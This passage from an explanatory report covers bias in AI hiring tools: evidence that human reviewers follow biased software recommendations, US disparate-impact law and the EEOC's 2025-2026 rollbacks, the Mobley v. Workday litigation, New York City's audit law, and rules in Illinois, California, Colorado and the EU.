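That is good evidence that the reordering didn't annoy customers, but accepted messages don't show who was hired. The method also judges fairness against the pool of matching candidates, so if a recruiter's search terms exclude most women, the reordered list will reproduce their small share. When Behzad and colleagues checked LinkedIn from outside years later, women were again short of their share near the top.

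The main objection to the algorithm is that it uses each candidate's gender. In the example, a woman who scored 89 goes ahead of a man who scored 92 because she is a woman. If the scores measure ability accurately, he has a fair complaint. If they underrate women by a few points, the algorithm's ranking is closer to the right order than the original one, but the algorithm can't distinguish these two cases. Editing activations avoids part of this problem because it needs group labels only for the texts used to set the direction, not for the applicants. How far the law lets an employer use group membership is a separate question.

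### Leaving the decision to a person

Most employers keep a person involved. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies let software reject applicants without human review. A reviewer can't help applicants the software has already removed from the list, but might correct its bias among those who remain.

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants did one round without advice and three with recommendations from a simulated AI, which could be balanced,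 moderately biased or severely biased.

The researchers analysed 1,526 rounds, after discarding those in which someone chose the unqualified candidate and some with a technical error. Participants chose three of the four qualified men, so they had to choose either two White candidates and one other, or one White candidate and two others. The table shows the estimated chance that they chose two White candidates.

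| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Favour White candidates about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Favour non-White candidates about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| Non-White candidates only | 9% | 14% |

People followed the AI's bias whichever group it favored. Their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's when the bias was moderate, and they resisted only slightly when it was severe.

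The 90 percent figure means that participants chose both recommended White men and one of the other two candidates nine times in ten, not that White candidates got 90 percent of the interviews. Each White candidate therefore had about a 95 percent chance of being selected and each non-White candidate about 55 percent, an impact ratio of 0.58. Without advice, the two groups' chances were nearly equal for high-status jobs.

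Taking an implicit association test first seemed to reduce the effect. The test is a sorting task that measures how readily people link race with status. Participants who took it first made less stereotyped choices, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so if the test helped, it may have done so by making them think about stereotypes.

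Scepticism about the AI helped only some of the time. People who called its advice unimportant shifted their choices by an average of 4 points when the severe recommendations matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when they went against stereotypes. They may have recognised the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one. This matters for current models because the gaps Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black candidates and women. However, this part of the analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

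The experiment probably overstates how closely a professional recruiter would follow bad advice. The participants had little time and no stake in the outcome, and the four main candidates were deliberately similar, so they lost nothing by following the AI. A recruiter who could see that the software had passed over a much better applicant might well overrule it. But shortlisting often involves choosing among people who look about equally good, and in that situation the reviewers added almost no protection. An employer could have reviewers record their own choices before seeing the software's. Wilson's team didn't test this, since its unaided round always came first and involved a separate choice.

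## What do the law and the courts require?

US law lets an employer use software that rejects one group more often than another, but the employer may have to justify using it. An applicant can bring a claim over such software without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The federal government turned against these claims in 2025, and in December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted to withdraw its main guidelines on them. The statute hasn't changed, and applicants are using it to sue Workday. Some cities and states have added rules of their own, but the best-known one, in New York City, has produced few public audits.

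### The three steps of a claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court first applied it to unintended effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company, a North Carolina utility, required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of the state's White men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

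Congress wrote this kind of liability into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the three steps of a claim that reaches trial:

1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
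3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

In the women's club example, where men and women were equally qualified, the model advanced every man and 60 percent of the women. A woman it rejected could point to that gap at the first step. The employer might answer that the model accurately predicts whom its recruiters would have hired, but this doesn't show that the club has anything to do with the job. If the court accepted the defence anyway, she could propose choosing interviewees by lottery, which would reduce the pool just as well without lowering its quality, since the applicants are equally qualified.

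Real applicants would find the first step harder, because they don't have the employer's records and often don't know which feature led to their rejection. The statute helps a little by allowing a court to treat the whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. But an applicant still needs enough evidence to reach the stage at which the employer must hand over its data.

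### What the 1978 Guidelines added

Title VII doesn't specify how large a disparity must be to count as an adverse impact or how an employer can prove that a test is job-related. The EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission answered both questions in 1978 with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines treated a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it by gathering evidence that linked it to the work.

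They described three kinds of evidence. For the payroll job, an employer could show that applicants with higher scores later made fewer payroll errors (criterion validity), use a test made up of real payroll tasks (content validity), or show that the test measures a trait the job has been shown to need, such as attention to detail (construct validity). The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 essential items of documentation for the first kind, 19 for the second and 25 for the third.

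A language model's match score would need the same sort of evidence. A vendor's statement that the score agrees with recruiters' choices is not enough if nobody has checked those choices against later performance. St George's Hospital Medical School found this when its program agreed with biased assessors.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Guidelines, not from Title VII. It guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges, and in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) four justices called it no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Judges also look at statistical significance. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance an unlikely explanation. An employer can therefore lose with a ratio of 0.85, or win with a ratio of 0.75 if it justifies its test.

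Good overall results don't protect an employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of White candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 22.9 percent of the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the White ones. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals and failing the test had kept them from being considered for promotion. By the same reasoning, a company that hires women and men at equal rates can be liable for a résumé screen that rejects too many women.

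### Why the federal government changed sides

In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department quotes his objection in the order that this liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' results differ. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact.

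On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach was unconstitutional. It reasoned that nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so the law may lead employers who fear a lawsuit to adjust their decisions until the results balance across groups. The Office argued that this means treating people differently by race, and that the government can't constitutionally push private companies to do what it may not do itself.

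The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion, holding that an employer may discard results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

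To avoid striking down part of Title VII, the Office of Legal Counsel reinterpreted it as a way to detect hidden intent. On this reading, aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are presumed to be job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. Applicants must prove from the outset that the specific practice caused the gap between groups. They must also identify an alternative that works equally well and costs the employer no more.

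A group of former EEOC chairs and other officials replied on July 1. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a summary by a law firm, gives their objections:

- Title VII was never limited to motive, since its 1964 text also bans practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities.
- The Justice Department relied heavily on Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and ignored the way the majority had reconciled the two kinds of claim.
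- It offered no evidence that the established rules push employers into race-based decisions.
- It borrowed from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a case about drawing congressional districts, which has little to do with hiring.
- Disparate-impact law is one of the few protections against automated hiring tools that nobody has validated.

The officials have the stronger argument about the statute. Congress put the words "for the position in question" into the employer's defence, and a presumption covering every aptitude test for every job makes them almost redundant. The opinion takes its looser standard, a "reasonable" way of serving a "valid" interest, from *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 case about a housing law that doesn't contain those words. Congress also declared in the 1991 Act that it was restoring the meaning "business necessity" had under *Griggs*, where Duke Power lost even though the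 lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that the company introduced one of its tests on the day Title VII took effect, so intent was a serious possibility. That may be a good reason to doubt the lower courts, but the Supreme Court didn't base its decision on it.

The constitutional concern is harder to dismiss because the majority in *Inclusive Communities* itself warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity could lead to quotas, and it called for a "robust causality requirement". The Court's membership has since changed, and a future Court could narrow Title VII further.

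In the opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that majority groups, whom earlier enforcement mostly overlooked, can bring disparate-impact claims on the same terms as minorities. If an employer's system favoured Black candidates and women, as the ones Karvonen and Marks tested did, the rejected White men could use the same three steps.

### The votes of December 2026

The EEOC's July agenda included rescinding the Uniform Guidelines and ending the annual EEO-1 report, in which private employers with at least 100 workers count their employees by job category, race and sex. According to the Associated Press story *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), carried by WGAU, the commission voted 2–1 on December 8 to end the report and also rescinded nearly 50-year-old guidelines on hiring and promotion, evidently the Uniform Guidelines.

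These were final votes, not proposals, but they don't change anyone's obligations immediately. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that a rule generally has to appear in the Federal Register with an effective date, and that most final rules take effect at least 30 days after that. The agenda had projected January 2027 for the Guidelines.

The withdrawal is also limited in scope. According to the agenda, it wouldn't affect how the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines interpret them. The agenda listed the Guidelines' record-keeping rules separately, as a proposal that still needed public comment. Those rules matter most to an auditor because they require employers to keep the records needed to compare selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such records, an auditor would often have to infer race from names.

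The loss of EEO-1 reports matters less for auditing software. The reports count people who already work for a company, so they can't show whom its software rejected or how many people in each group applied. They mainly help investigators decide where to look. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), the data usually can't prove discrimination but are often among the first things investigators check. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against ending the report, gave the example of Allied Services, a waste company that in April settled a lawsuit alleging that it had rejected qualified women as drivers. Its reports had shown one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years.

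In its July proposal, the EEOC (2026) argued that the reports encourage employers to discriminate against people who aren't considered minorities, and that collecting racial data from every large employer, even when no one has filed a complaint, may be unconstitutional. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that some companies had used the figures to set diversity targets and paid managers for meeting them. The agency can still demand data from an employer it is investigating. California and Illinois require similar reports from companies, so those states will still collect some of the information.

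In October the commission also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). A web form that automatically rejects anyone with a conviction therefore faces less federal scrutiny, though an applicant can still challenge it.

### What applicants and employers can still do

An agency can withdraw its guidelines and decline to bring cases, but only Congress can repeal the three-step test, and only the courts can settle what it means. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use the test, and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't bind federal judges. Before suing, an applicant must file a complaint with the EEOC, but can then ask for a notice that permits a lawsuit, even if the agency won't pursue the case.

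Private lawsuits are a weak replacement for federal enforcement. The EEOC can demand a company's records before anyone sues, while an individual usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before getting them. A disparate-impact claim under Title VII can lead to back pay and a change in the practice, but not to damages for distress or punitive damages, so a lawyer may see little money in it unless many applicants sue together.

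Employers also lose the Guidelines' method for proving that a test is job-related, which courts had long accepted. National Law Review points out that employers must still make the same defence, now without an official method. An employer that throws away its validation studies could need them in court.

Employers who discover a gap can't simply adjust the scores to close it. Since 1991, Title VII has banned changing employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Adding three points to every woman's score would break that rule even if the test underrated women by exactly three points. It is less clear whether the ban covers reordering search results, as LinkedIn did, because a recruiter's search may not count as an employment test. But preferring a candidate because of her sex still risks a claim of disparate treatment.

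Changing the tool before using it is safer. The majority in *Ricci* said an employer designing a test may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. Dropping the club from the model, or validating the score against actual performance, would fit that description. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, under which even a neutral change is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer who removes a useless feature should therefore be able to show that it was useless, not only that removing it raised a ratio.

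### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in a California federal court in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He says that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this, and no court has decided whether he is right.

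The court first had to decide whether applicants could sue Workday, which made the software but wasn't going to employ any of them. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers. But the discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 she allowed the case to continue on that theory. If the allegations are true, employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject and whom to advance, and its software was taking part in those decisions rather than mechanically applying each employer's criteria. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

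The ruling gives vendors a reason to test their products. If only employers were liable, each customer would have to discover a fault that the vendor could find once for all of them. But under the ruling, a vendor's liability also depends on what its software did. Ranking applications may count as making a hiring decision, but storing them doesn't.

In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. It covers other applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools had allegedly denied a recommendation since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In July the judge extended the group to people scored or screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion expressly excludes age claims, so it offers no argument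 against this part of the case.

On the race claim, the plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify a class of Black applicants, who would be included unless they opted out. They challenge Workday's matching features, including Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, and rely partly on a Workday witness's testimony about how many applications the product handles. In November, Workday asked the judge to refuse, arguing that its customers configure the features differently and make the hiring decisions themselves. The judge is due to hear arguments on March 9, 2027.

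Mobley's case resembles *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion. Local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion, so no single answer could settle all the women's claims. Mobley's lawyers have a stronger argument if the same scoring model assessed everyone, because the court could then decide once whether that model disadvantages Black applicants, but their argument is weaker if each employer's settings made the model behave differently for every job.

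The number of applications doesn't help answer that question or show a racial gap. The plaintiffs need results, broken down by job, for the Black and other applicants whom the features scored. The pymetrics study found adverse impact against Black applicants in only about one position in ten, although one vendor had scored the applicants for all the positions. If Workday's data looked similar, the court might approve a class for some jobs or settings but not for the whole product. The decision on certification wouldn't establish whether the tools discriminate.

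Another lawsuit doesn't depend on proving a gap between groups. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which makes software that scores candidates, in a California state court. They allege that it gathers information about applicants and rates their likely success from 0 to 5 without telling them. They argue that these ratings are consumer reports, like credit reports, under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide. If the plaintiffs win, applicants would have the right to know about a report, see what it recorded about them, such as a missing payroll certificate, and dispute mistakes. These rights wouldn't require the scores to be fair to women or minorities.

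### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

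The auditor must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. That goes further than the federal record-keeping rules. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

Using the median can hide a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, so the published audit shows no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and all ten are men, no woman gets an interview.

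The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone suing under Title VII. Auditors don't have to examine age or disability, or check whether the software rejects qualified people more often in one group. They may leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The city forbids them to infer a person's race or sex when it is missing, which avoids the errors of guessing from names but leaves out everyone who didn't answer.

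An employer can rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide a gap in individual jobs, as it would have for pymetrics.

The law's biggest gap is that it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at a ranked list and then decide for themselves can conclude that the law doesn't apply. Yet in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people who were free to decide for themselves mostly followed the software's bias.

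For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The 373 that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used an automated screening tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the legal definition. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations, and the researchers call this situation null compliance. Employers with bad results also have a reason to stop using a tool or argue that it isn't covered, so the published audits probably show less bias than a complete set would.

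New York City has done little to check whether employers comply with its audit requirement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone that an audit is missing, so the low number of complaints doesn't show that employers are complying.

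### Other states and the European Union

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion or dismissal. It also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or another protected trait. Employers must tell people when they use AI in these decisions, but they don't have to audit it. A rejected applicant therefore has a state-law claim that doesn't depend on the EEOC, but still has to find the evidence.

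California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which helps people trying to obtain it. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test carefully, though the regulations don't require testing. The regulations also cover agents who carry out an employer's hiring functions, much as Judge Lin's ruling does.

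Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and employers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed that law and then replaced it in 2026, so employers who were preparing for the earlier law have to check their plans against the new one.

The European Union's AI Act regulates hiring software without waiting for a complaint. Software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates counts as high-risk under the Act. Its developers must manage risks, examine their training data for bias and keep technical records, and employers must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, rejected applicants must rely mainly on existing equality and data-protection law.

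The Act also addresses the difficulty of obtaining racial data, which American auditors face too. European data-protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive and generally bans processing it, so a developer may be unable to check whether its tool disadvantages a racial minority. Article 10(5) of the Act, as passed in 2024, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The developer must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex isn't on the list of sensitive data, so developers can test for gender gaps under the ordinary rules. Applicants still don't have to provide racial data under the exception, so an audit of real applicants will miss those who decline.
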